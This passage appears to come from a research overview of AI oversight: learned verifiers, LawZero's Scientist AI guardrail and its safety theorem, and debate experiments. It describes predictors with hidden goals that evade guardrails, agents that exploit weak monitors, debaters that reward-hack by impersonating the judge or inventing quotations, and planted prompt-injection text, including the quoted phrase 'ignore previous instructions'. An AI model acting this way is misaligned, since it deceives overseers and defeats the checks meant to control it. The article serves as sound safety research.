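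Developers can train a world model on recorded data instead of writing a simulator by hand. Some of these models generate a video of what would happen if the robot acted in a certain way, and a second AI model judges whether the video shows success. This saves the time of a real trial but adds another source of error, because the video may show the robot succeeding where it would really fail. In tests of one such system, GE-Sim 2.0, the judge's accuracy on generated videos and on real recordings of the same tasks differed by eight percentage points. The developers attribute the difference to flaws in the generated videos. For two other systems, WorldEval and WorldGym, nobody had measured the judge's errors on generated videos.

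Better predictions would not fully solve this. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) argues that a safety case needs to establish what would happen if conditions changed, while learned models mostly learn which things tend to occur together. For example, if the drivers in the training data slowed down in fog, a model might predict few collisions in fog even for a car that doesn't slow down. Learned models also don't usually come with stated conditions under which their predictions hold, so a monitor has nothing like the 30 °C limit to check.

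A statistical method called *conformal prediction* can supply an error margin. Researchers run the predictor on cases with known outcomes, record its errors and choose a margin large enough to cover, say, 95% of them. The margin should cover the errors in about 95% of new cases if those cases come from the same source as the old ones. Lindemann and colleagues used this method to warn several time steps ahead that a robot was about to break a rule. But if developers train the robot against the checker, the robot's behaviour changes, so new cases no longer resemble the old ones and the 95% figure may no longer hold.

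This problem gets worse when an AI system searches for actions the verifier will accept. Suppose the battery model is wrong about only one charging plan in 10,000, a pattern of pulses that charges very fast but overheats one spot. The model would look excellent when tested on randomly chosen plans. But an AI system that tried thousands of plans and kept the fastest-charging one that passed might pick that plan. The δ that matters is the model's error for the action the AI system chooses, which can be much larger than its error for typical actions.

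Wan and colleagues found little research on how far developers can train a robot against a learned verifier before the verifier's scores stop reflecting how well the robot does the task. They suggest measuring this with held-out checkers, which aren't used in training. If training raises a robot's score by 20 points with the training verifier but by only 5 with the held-out checkers, the held-out checkers confirm only a quarter of the apparent improvement.

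## A predictor that judges other AIs' actions: Scientist AI

Guaranteed Safe AI needs a formal definition of harm, and nobody has one for most harms to people. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of that proposal, now leads research at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that wants to judge AI systems' actions without such a definition. People would describe the harm in ordinary language, and a trained model would estimate how likely an action is to cause it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a formula for harm is "essentially impossible" where people and society are involved.

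*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes LawZero's Scientist AI design and presents a mathematical argument that it is unlikely to turn out dangerous. The core of the design is the *Predictor*, a neural network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Code around the Predictor, called the *scaffold*, sends it queries and acts on the results. To guard another AI system, the scaffold would query the Predictor for the probability that each proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if that probability is too high.

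### Keeping "someone claimed X" apart from "X"

A language model first learns to continue human text, so it learns to write what a person would write, whether or not that is true. Bengio and colleagues think models can pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, in the same way.

The Predictor would learn from roughly the same text, but a step called *contextualisation* would rewrite it first. Suppose a manufacturer claims on its website that a cleaning fluid does not damage copper pipes. Contextualisation would replace this with a record that the manufacturer made the claim, and when and where, which is true even if the claim is false. Measurements, program outputs and proved theorems would enter the data as facts, in a visibly different format. Nearly everything else would enter as something that somebody said. The paper sets out what contextualisation must achieve but does not provide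 a program that does it.

The Predictor then has to explain why people said what they did. A second trained model, the *Explainer*, generates hypotheses to explain a record, and the Predictor assigns each one a probability. When the record contains a claim, one hypothesis must be that the claim is true.

Training pushes these probabilities towards the *Bayesian posterior*, which is what one gets by starting with some initial beliefs and updating them correctly on all the data. A small example, with invented numbers, shows how this works for the cleaning fluid:

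1. Before any evidence, the chance that the fluid corrodes copper is 50%.
2. The manufacturer says that it doesn't. Manufacturers say this 90% of the time when a fluid is harmless and 45% of the time when it is corrosive, so the chance of corrosion falls to 33%.
3. A laboratory record shows that copper samples lost weight in the fluid. This happens 90% of the time with a corrosive fluid and 5% of the time with a harmless one, so the chance of corrosion rises to 90%.

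A thousand shops copying the manufacturer's sentence would have changed little, because the original claim already explains the copies. A model that imitates text, however, might have repeated the sentence because it was so common.

The Explainer also helps with new questions. Suppose someone asks whether using the fluid will cause a leak within a month. The Explainer proposes corrosion as a relevant hypothesis. If the fluid corrodes copper, the chance of a leak is 1.1%. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.1%, the same as without the fluid. The system weights the two cases by their probabilities, 0.9 × 1.1% + 0.1 × 0.1%, and answers 1%. People can inspect the hypotheses behind the answer.

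All this depends on the factual format keeping its meaning in subjects such as psychology and politics, where the data contain very few verified facts. Bengio and colleagues expect it to, because one fact about the world can explain many separate reports. They list this as an assumption to test, for example by checking that the Predictor answers paraphrases and translations of a question consistently. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that if the format didn't carry over, the Predictor would give uncertain answers. That seems optimistic, because the format could also come to mean "what most people believe", and the Predictor would then be confidently wrong.

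### Training that ignores consequences

An accurate predictor could still have a goal of its own. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup correctly. The player can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. Bengio raises the same objection to training a predictor with rewards for future accuracy, because the predictor could earn more reward by making the world easier to predict.

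LawZero's answer is *consequence-invariant* training, in which no part of the process may reward, rank or select a Predictor for the effects of its answers. The training signal depends only on a fixed set of past data. Developers also can't choose between saved versions of the Predictor based on the results their answers had in the world. They may record those results and add them to the data for a later training run, which treats them as ordinary observations.

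The Predictor can still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, which matters when predictions are self-fulfilling. If voters believe whatever the system says about an election, it could name either of two candidates and be right. The scaffold therefore has the Predictor forecast what would happen if each answer were published, then chooses among those that would prove correct using written rules that people can audit.

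Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically. Roughly, training must treat two futures alike if they share the same past and were equally likely beforehand. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance of moving up equals the chance the Predictor announces, provided that is between 25% and 75%. A Predictor with a hidden goal of reaching 5 could steer the number there by announcing 75% whenever it was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above, and every announcement would be accurate. A Predictor that treats up and down as mirror images can't do this, because if it pushes the number up from −3, it must push it down from 3. The protection is only partial, because such a Predictor could still steer the number towards 0.

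The rule applies to the training process, so a particular Predictor could still end up lopsided by accident. Bengio and colleagues also concede that the mathematical version is hard to test from the outside, and that how exactly it relates to the plain-language rule needs more study.

### The guardrail rule

The guardrail uses two estimates from the Predictor: the probability of harm if the action goes ahead (p₁) and the probability if the system abstains (p₀). It converts each to *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and blocks the action if the log-odds rise by at least a threshold α:

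ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) ≥ α

Suppose an AI agent that manages a building proposes to clean the pipes with the fluid, and the harm is a leak within a month. The probability of a leak is 0.1% if the agent doesn't use the fluid and 1% if it does. Using the fluid raises the log-odds from about −6.9 to about −4.6, an increase of about 2.3, or roughly tenfold in the odds. A threshold of 1 would block the action, and a threshold of 3 would allow it. People have to choose the threshold, because it depends on how much extra risk they will accept.

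Log-odds mostly track the relative change in a small risk, which has some odd effects:

| Probability of harm without the action | With the action | Rise in log-odds | Verdict if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2.3 | Block |
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 2.3 | Block |
| 30% | 40% | 0.4 | Allow |

The rule blocks an action that adds nine chances in a million and allows one that adds ten percentage points, so it is lenient in situations that are already dangerous. Bengio and colleagues also set a floor and treat any lower probability as equal to it. With a floor of 0.01%, the action in the second row would appear to add no risk. The designers therefore have to choose the floor as carefully as the threshold.

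The same rule applies to the system's own answers. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. The scaffold then obtains an estimate of 30% for the chance that giving the user this number would lead to harm. That is far too high for a deadly toxin, so the user gets no prediction.

The rule assumes that abstaining is safe. But if an agent has already shut off a building's water and started draining the pipes, stopping halfway could be riskier than continuing. Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail for agents needs a cautious default action rather than simply abstaining.

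Small risks can also add up. If ten actions each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.5, a threshold of 1 would allow all of them. If their effects added, the probability of harm would rise from 0.1% to about 13%. The paper sets a separate limit on the total risk over a whole deployment, but it doesn't specify how to make individual decisions so that the total stays within it.

*G-CARB* (2026) found this problem in recorded runs of AI agents on AgentDojo, a test in which text returned by the agent's tools may contain planted instructions. Agents with a low rate of harmful steps could still do substantial harm over a whole run. The researchers kept a running ledger of harms, such as leaks of private data and unauthorised payments, and used it to calibrate rules for stopping the agent. These rules kept the average harm per run within a set budget. LawZero could presumably do something similar,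 and Bengio and colleagues mention a risk budget as an option.

### The safety theorem

A Predictor with a hidden goal could get past the guardrail by underestimating the risk of actions that serve that goal. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set amount, compared with a system that always abstains. They argue that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor.

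They start from the claim that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Their example is a guardrail that fails to stop a mental-health chatbot from making many initially healthy users severely ill. The chatbot would probably have to influence each user gradually, so the guardrail would have to misjudge turn after turn as safe. If this took 100 errors for each of 100 users, the guardrail would have to make 10,000 errors. If 1% of Predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of Predictors that made all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

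The theorem doesn't assume independence. It groups Predictors with similar *training loss*, a measure of how far their answers are from the Bayesian posterior. According to the theorem, the probability of having a dangerous Predictor at any point in training is at most R × C. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the networks' parameters are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

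The proof takes only a few lines, because the hard part is in the assumptions:

- **Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss.** Most ways of being wrong have nothing to do with any particular harmful plan, so few Predictors should have exactly the errors that the plan needs.
- **Training does not strongly favour them.** Consequence-invariant training never rewards a Predictor for causing harm, so it could favour the dangerous ones only through an accidental connection with something it does reward.
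- **The ideal answers would be safe.** If the guardrail used the exact Bayesian posterior, the total risk over the deployment would have to stay within the limit. The theorem's inequality doesn't need this, but the wider safety argument does, because training moves the Predictor towards those answers.
- **The initial beliefs and the data are neutral.** Nobody has chosen them to steer the system towards harm.

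Nobody can compute R or C directly. The case for a small R is also weaker than the figure 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes it look, because a neural network's errors do not occur at random. A Predictor that wrongly treated emotional dependence on a chatbot as harmless could approve all 10,000 turns because of that one mistake. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the relevant errors barely affect the training loss.

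Bengio also told 80,000 Hours, in a simpler version of the argument, that the system is protected against anything a randomly initialised network couldn't do. This is reassuring about a typical random network, which can't do anything useful. But the theorem also requires dangerous Predictors to be rare among the very few random networks that happen to predict well, and those networks would be capable.

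Researchers could refute the claim by training many Predictors and finding a lot of dangerous ones with similar losses, but failing to find any would not prove it. For readers who doubt the assumption about training, the paper offers a weaker result. If the Predictor gets ever closer to the Bayesian posterior, and the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the system becomes safe in the limit. This gives no assurance about a Predictor that is still some way from the posterior, as any real one would be.

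### What the theorem does not cover

Bengio and colleagues limit the result to a single Predictor developing hidden goals. They exclude:

- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power
- people who use an honest Predictor to do harm
- larger agents built on top of the Predictor
- attacks through specially written inputs
- groups of Predictors that interact with one another

The theorem also measures risk by the Bayesian posterior, not by what would really happen. If the data contain no sign that a substance is toxic, even a perfect Predictor may approve its use, and that Predictor would not count as dangerous under the theorem.

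A guardrail with no hidden goals could still have a high false-acceptance rate, so excluding honest mistakes leaves out much of what a user wants to know about it.

What the Predictor reports may also differ from what its network represents internally. AI safety researchers call the problem of uncovering those internal representations *eliciting latent knowledge*. The Explainer has to put its hypotheses into words, and training penalises inconsistent explanations, so a hidden plan should be hard to sustain. But Bengio and colleagues accept that the network could encode beliefs that are never put into words, and they call the problem only partly solved.

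### Dangerous advice, experiments and time

Critics of Scientist AI point out that an honest answer can be dangerous. If someone asks for the most promising way to cure cancer, the true answer might involve building a powerful AI agent. A user could also turn the Predictor into an agent by asking which of many actions would most probably achieve a goal and then taking that action. Similarly, a program that only rates chess moves can be used to play chess if someone makes the moves it rates highest.

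LawZero accepts much of this. It says its training produces "neither sycophant nor schemer", but not a saint either. The guardrail is there to stop honest answers that would do harm, and Bengio plans to build an agent out of the Predictor. The difference, in LawZero's view, is that the agent's goals would be written in the scaffold, where people can read them. This is an advantage, since an honest Predictor wouldn't adjust its answers to get its user to do something. But the user is then relying on the guardrail's accuracy, which the theorem doesn't cover.

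Another objection is that a system can't learn how the world works just by reading about it. Two things may occur together because one causes the other or because something else causes both, and the usual way to find out which is to intervene. Bengio replies that the data would include the results of other people's experiments and records of what other agents did. A good predictor can also estimate how informative a new experiment would be, so a scaffold could select informative experiments that the guardrail rates as safe.

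A passive learner can still learn something about causes, because a record of somebody else's experiment shows what happened when they intervened. It's less clear that Scientist AI could keep up with a system that learns continuously from its own actions. Bengio and colleagues rule out training the Predictor on the consequences of its own actions, because that would bring back the incentives they want to remove. Bengio nevertheless expects Scientist AI to be at least as capable as current models because it would reason in a more structured way, though nobody has shown this yet.

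The most practical worry is that the method will come too late. AI companies are competing to build more capable agents, and Bengio thinks this leaves them little attention for a different approach. When he spoke to 80,000 Hours in the spring of 2026, LawZero had raised about $35 million. He agreed that building a guardrail as capable as the system it monitors would roughly double the computing cost.

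Bengio responds by proposing to work in stages. The guardrail comes first because companies could add it to their existing systems, which might allow time to develop the rest. LawZero could build an early version by further training an existing language model with the new objective and data. He argues that even a 1% chance of catastrophe makes this approach worth trying, though he doesn't promise that it will work.

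However, the theorem assumes that training starts from a random network. Bengio says the guarantees no longer hold if training starts from an existing model, although he thinks the result would probably be fine. The version trained from an existing model is the most likely to arrive in time, but the theorem doesn't cover it, so the case for it will have to come from tests.

### How independent the guardrail would be

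When the guardrail judges the Predictor's own answers, the same network produces both the answers and the judgments, so the guardrail isn't a separate checker. It would be much more independent of another company's agent, because its training would differ and it would gain nothing from the agent's success. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, contrasted this with Anthropic's use of its Mythos model to monitor Mythos. He argued that an independent judge would be useful even if it were less intelligent, and Bengio agreed.

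But the guardrail and the agent would learn from largely the same human text. Suppose the laboratory record for the cleaning fluid is missing and both systems have only the manufacturer's claim. An agent that believes the claim proposes to use the fluid. The Predictor puts the chance of corrosion at 33% and the chance of a leak at about 0.43%. The log-odds of a leak rise by about 1.5, so a threshold of 1 still blocks the action. The guardrail reaches a different verdict from the same text because it treats the claim only as something the manufacturer said.

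The Predictor also has to learn from that text how much to trust manufacturers. If the text led it to estimate that they call corrosive fluids harmless only 1% of the time, instead of 45%, it would put the chance of corrosion at about 1%. The log-odds would rise by only 0.1, and the guardrail would approve the agent's mistake. Nobody has measured how often a Scientist AI guardrail would share an agent's errors. Models from different developers often accept the same false claims, so shared errors may not be rare.

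The guardrail's evidence depends on what the scaffold supplies. The Predictor has no memory of earlier questions, so it can detect that a chatbot is gradually influencing a user only if the scaffold supplies the conversation so far. If the scaffold supplies only the agent's description of an action, the guardrail has no independent evidence of the action. Contextualisation should at least make the guardrail harder to mislead with words. If the agent writes "this is safe" or "ignore previous instructions", the Predictor receives a record that the agent wrote those words, not an instruction. Bengio and colleagues expect this to help against such attacks but don't claim it would stop them all.

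A capable agent could also look for actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates. Bengio calls the fully adversarial case "hopeless", because no neural network is perfect and a determined opponent will find its errors. He proposes having the Predictor estimate how reliable each of its answers is, and training the agent not to exploit the guardrail where that reliability is low. But this requires control over both systems. LawZero would have that control with its own future agent, in which a single network would both choose and judge actions, but not with its first product, which is supposed to guard other companies' agents.

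Bengio's views on the guardrail's size are also hard to reconcile. He says it can use less computing power than a leading model because it specialises in predicting harm. But he criticises the small monitors companies use today, saying a smarter agent could find loopholes in them.

### Tests so far

LawZero has not yet published results from a working guardrail. In late November 2026, its research list contained an overview of the design, a paper on the risks of AI agents and a study of whether language models detect disturbances to their internal activity. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported in July that LawZero had about 40 staff and had not decided what its eventual product would be. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

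Bengio described two planned experiments to 80,000 Hours. In one, LawZero would train small models (fewer than about 10 billion parameters) from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would give an existing model more and more of the new training and measure whether it became less deceptive without becoming less capable. Early work ran into a problem with measuring capability. Most of the openly available models LawZero tried got worse at standard benchmarks after a little further training of any kind, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks.

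Other groups have built guardrails that share some parts with LawZero's. *CORA* (2026) describes one for agents that operate a phone. A small model called the Guardian gives each proposed action a risk score, and the action goes ahead if the score is no higher than a threshold. Otherwise a second model explains the risk and recommends stopping, asking the user or thinking again. The researchers set the threshold using labelled examples, to keep harm within a chosen limit. Like LawZero's guardrail, the Guardian returns a number instead of a written opinion. But it learns from actions already labelled as harmful or harmless, whereas the Predictor is supposed to work out the harm from a general understanding of the world.

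Ordinary language models make mediocre guardrails. In *OSGuard* (2026), models judged whether the actions of computer-using agents were allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which now has stronger successors, was right 60.2% of the time. The most balanced model scored 0.76 out of 1 at detecting unsafe actions, on a measure that combines the share of unsafe actions caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

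The researchers also tested DeAction, a guardrail that another team had introduced with a different benchmark. On the part of the test with explicitly unsafe proposals, DeAction running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right only 35.2% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the same model with simple instructions. LawZero's guardrail would face a similar difficulty, because it would have to judge agents that didn't exist when its training data were collected.

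## Debate between two AIs before a weaker judge

Bengio worries that a capable agent would find loopholes in a monitor much weaker than itself. Debate helps the weak monitor by adding a second AI, as capable as the first, which gains by exposing the first one's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

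Two AIs see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI, decides which gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, but both AIs may give the same answer, so neither has to defend something false. The debate supplies the reward during training, and afterwards a user needs only the answer.

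In an example from the paper, someone asks where to go on holiday. One AI suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which the judge prefers. The first AI objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this one line of argument, but if both debaters always choose their strongest reply, it is also evidence about all the arguments they left out. The proposal therefore depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

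### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose a company's account had 1,024 transactions last year, and two AIs, Alice and Bob, disagree about the closing balance. The judge has time to check only one transaction.

Alice states the balance after transaction 512. If Bob accepts this figure, the disagreement must arise later in the year. If Bob rejects it, the disagreement has already arisen by then. Either way, half of the transactions drop out, and the two AIs repeat the procedure on the other half:

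| Round | Alice states the balance after transaction | Bob's response | Transactions still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Rejects | 1–512 |
| 2 | 256 | Accepts | 257–512 |
| 3 | 384 | Accepts | 385–512 |
| 4 | 448 | Rejects | 385–448 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 389 | Rejects | 389 only |

Alice and Bob now agree that the account held £2,140 before transaction 389. Alice says it held £2,275 afterwards, and Bob says £2,175. The judge looks up the transaction, finds a deposit of £35 and rules for Bob.

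If Alice's closing balance is wrong, she cannot hide the error through her choice of midpoint figures, because at least one half of the disputed stretch will always contain a mistake. If all her figures are right, they will match whichever transaction Bob ends on. Doubling the number of transactions adds only one round, so a dispute over a billion transactions would take 30 rounds.

However, Bob has to know the correct balance at each midpoint, which means doing the whole calculation. Each step must also have one definite result, so this version doesn't work for a process that involves chance, as Irving and colleagues note.

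### What perfect debaters could establish

Debate can also settle some claims that have no known short proof, such as the claim that *no* guest list obeys a set of rules like those in the opening section. Alice makes that claim, and Bob tries to produce a list that obeys the rules. If he succeeds, the judge can confirm that the list works, and Alice loses. If he fails, Alice wins, and the verdict is right as long as Bob would have found a list if one existed.

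More turns allow harder questions. For a question q, let H be a quick test that the judge applies to the finished debate. Alice has a winning strategy if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

This means that Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, for every reply x₁ from Bob, she has a further statement x₂, and so on, until the judge accepts. Computer scientists already knew that formulas of this kind describe exactly the problems in the class PSPACE, provided the number of turns grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, as well as problems such as perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. So with perfect debaters, a judge who can only do quick checks could correctly answer any question in PSPACE.

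The debaters may need unlimited computing power to play perfectly, and the judge must apply the test without error. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy and don't expect practical systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

The theorem also doesn't show that training would find the winning strategies. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak et al., 2026) studies debaters that have to learn from the verdicts what the judge will accept. Suppose the best learner would make d mistakes in total with a judge who never errs. The paper constructs cases where k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. A learner that sees ordinary labels instead, k of them wrong, can keep its total mistakes close to k when k is large. The paper also constructs cases where opposed debaters never learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters would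 after a fixed number of mistakes.

Irving and colleagues did one small experiment, on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that could see only six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. Two programs that could see the whole image then took turns choosing pixels to reveal, which they couldn't falsify. The honest program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The honest program won on 88.9% of the images, even though the researchers counted an image as lost if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. It won only 74.4% of the time when the dishonest program didn't have to commit to a digit at the start.

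### Hidden evidence and visible answers

Later researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI or person argues for an answer unopposed. Many early experiments used reading-comprehension questions about long texts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that short debates at first failed to make judges more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Julian Michael and colleagues, 2023) found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read the text and the judge could not. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker models judge in this setting, and that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate.

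In the same year, a team led by Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind extended the comparison to mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge has all the information but less skill in using it than the debaters. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. This suggests that part of the earlier gain came from debaters quoting passages the judge hadn't seen, which is useful but doesn't show that debate helps a judge check reasoning.

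Consultancy is also easy to beat if the researchers make the consultant defend an answer it wouldn't have chosen. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed that handicap in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its own solution. In the debate version, a second copy of the model acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right.

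They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The judge's score, out of 100, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions:

| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in score, debate compared with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the judge's instructions |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
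| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge's false-acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better at this than the judge.

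The judges in those two pairs also checked solutions less often when there was a critic. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the solution itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. With a critic, it tended to summarise what the critic had said instead of testing it.

It is hard to tell from five pairs which difference matters most. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) is a later account of the work that also covers mathematics problems. It instead describes the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

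Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, 94% to 99% of the verdicts stayed the same in the pairs that benefited. This result fits poorly with the original theory, in which debaters need many rounds to expose a liar. In these experiments, one critique was enough and took less compute. Adding a second consultant did not produce the same gain on the programming problems.

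### People as judges

Carro and colleagues tested debate on 507 people. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten topics in science and technology that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements in three turns each, of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic.

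Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. So debate did help people correct false beliefs, but with only two options, 57.6% is not much better than guessing. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3%.

AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. When the researchers didn't give them a prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to about 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. These models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from a debate and more chances to be misled by it.

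A debater can also win people over by style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AIs debate who committed the crime in four detective stories. In some versions, one side used a manipulative technique, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy or repeated reliance on an early impression. The techniques moved the verdicts of 369 people towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was right or wrong. The researchers chose manipulations that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so those in ordinary debates may be weaker.

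People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The speaking order was fixed within each story, so differences between the four stories could explain some of this gap. Only 30% of people correctly identified the manipulative side, but doing so seemed to help. They voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

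The debaters in this study used these techniques because the researchers told them to. Training could also lead debaters to use them without being told, since it rewards whatever persuades the judge.

### Training the debaters

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, but most experiments have used models that were not trained to debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained the debaters in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an LLM judge supplies the reward. One debater, Alice, solves a competition mathematics problem, and the other, Bob, criticises the solution. A weaker model from Google's Gemini family then decides whether Alice's final answer is right.

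The judge gives eight separate verdicts on each solution. If six favour Alice, Alice's reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

When Alice trained without Bob, its reward kept rising, but the share of right answers peaked and then fell. Alice had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%.

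With Bob, the judge remained accurate for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. Her peak accuracy on problems held out from training was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small. Avoiding the later decline matters more, because on tasks without an answer key, developers wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked and so couldn't stop training at the right moment.

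Bob also learned to fool the judge. In preliminary runs with no length limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Accuracy collapsed in those runs, according to a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton with the same title as the paper. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though they may also have kept Bob from explaining subtle errors. Even with the limits, Bob used capital letters and quibbled over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution.

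Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some of this. They compare Bob to a highly motivated lawyer who makes the strongest case regardless of the truth. Developers keep only Alice's first response, so a lie from Bob does no harm if it leads Alice to better solutions. This is partly right, but a judge who believes Bob's false objections will reject correct answers, and training will then discourage Alice from giving them. Kenton and colleagues describe another team's experiment in which the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The model in Alice's role still became more accurate, so false rejections don't necessarily ruin training.

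An extra turn, in which Alice replies to Bob, made no difference with the standard judge, but it helped when the researchers turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. This partly counters the finding that rebuttals are useless. They may matter more when the judge can't work out the answer for itself, which is the situation debate is meant to address.

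The researchers got a less encouraging result when they trained a version of Bob that was rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, with the reward calculated from the correct answers. This version made slow progress. A separate version learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well, so the difficulty was apparently more in convincing the judge than in knowing the right answer.

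### Flaws that neither side can find

In the bank example, Bob could locate the faulty transaction by working out every balance. Many arguments can't be checked that way. Suppose Alice presents a 1,024-step argument for a false conclusion, and finding the one wrong step would take more work than either AI can do. Bob may have good reasons to doubt the conclusion but has to guess at each halving which half contains the flaw. The chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. After any wrong guess, the debate ends on a sound step and the judge rules for Alice.

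This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. Alice needn't know where the flaw is either, so questioning Alice won't reveal it. Distrusting long arguments doesn't solve the problem, because Bob would be equally unable to point to a flaw in a correct one. A judge who treats all unrefuted arguments the same way will either accept some bad ones or reject good ones.

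The PSPACE theorem avoids the problem by assuming that Bob has enough computing power to find any flaw. Real debaters lack that power, so theorists have looked for rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power can still win.

### Debates that follow an agreed procedure

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes a form of debate in which the honest side's work stays feasible even if the dishonest side can do exponentially more. The debate has to be about the outcome of an agreed procedure, which may include steps that call for human judgment. For example, the procedure might be to judge whether a reasonable person would find each clause of a contract unfair, then combine the answers.

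Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out a version that allows for people giving different answers to the same question:

1. At each step, Alice states the probability of a "yes", given what has happened so far.
2. If Bob accepts the figure, the debaters draw an answer with that probability and move on. They each contribute to the random number, so neither can control the draw.
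3. If Bob objects, the debate stops. The judge samples that one step many times, asking people again if it calls for human judgment, and compares the share of "yes" answers with Alice's figure.
4. Alice loses if the two differ by more than a small margin. Otherwise Bob loses.

The procedure is fixed and Bob can carry out each step too, so Bob doesn't have to search for a hidden flaw in an argument Alice chose. The outcome also must not change much when the probabilities change slightly. Otherwise, small errors that the judge can't detect could add up to a wrong answer.

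The theory uses a generous definition of efficiency. In the version that Holland and colleagues print, the judge would have to sample a disputed step millions of times, even for a procedure with low sensitivity. This number doesn't grow with the length of the procedure, and theorists rarely try to make such constants small, but nobody could ask people the same question that often. The larger restriction is that somebody has to supply the procedure. This kind of debate can't help if an AI system knows that an answer is right but no manageable series of steps leads to it.

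### Debates that limit sensitivity

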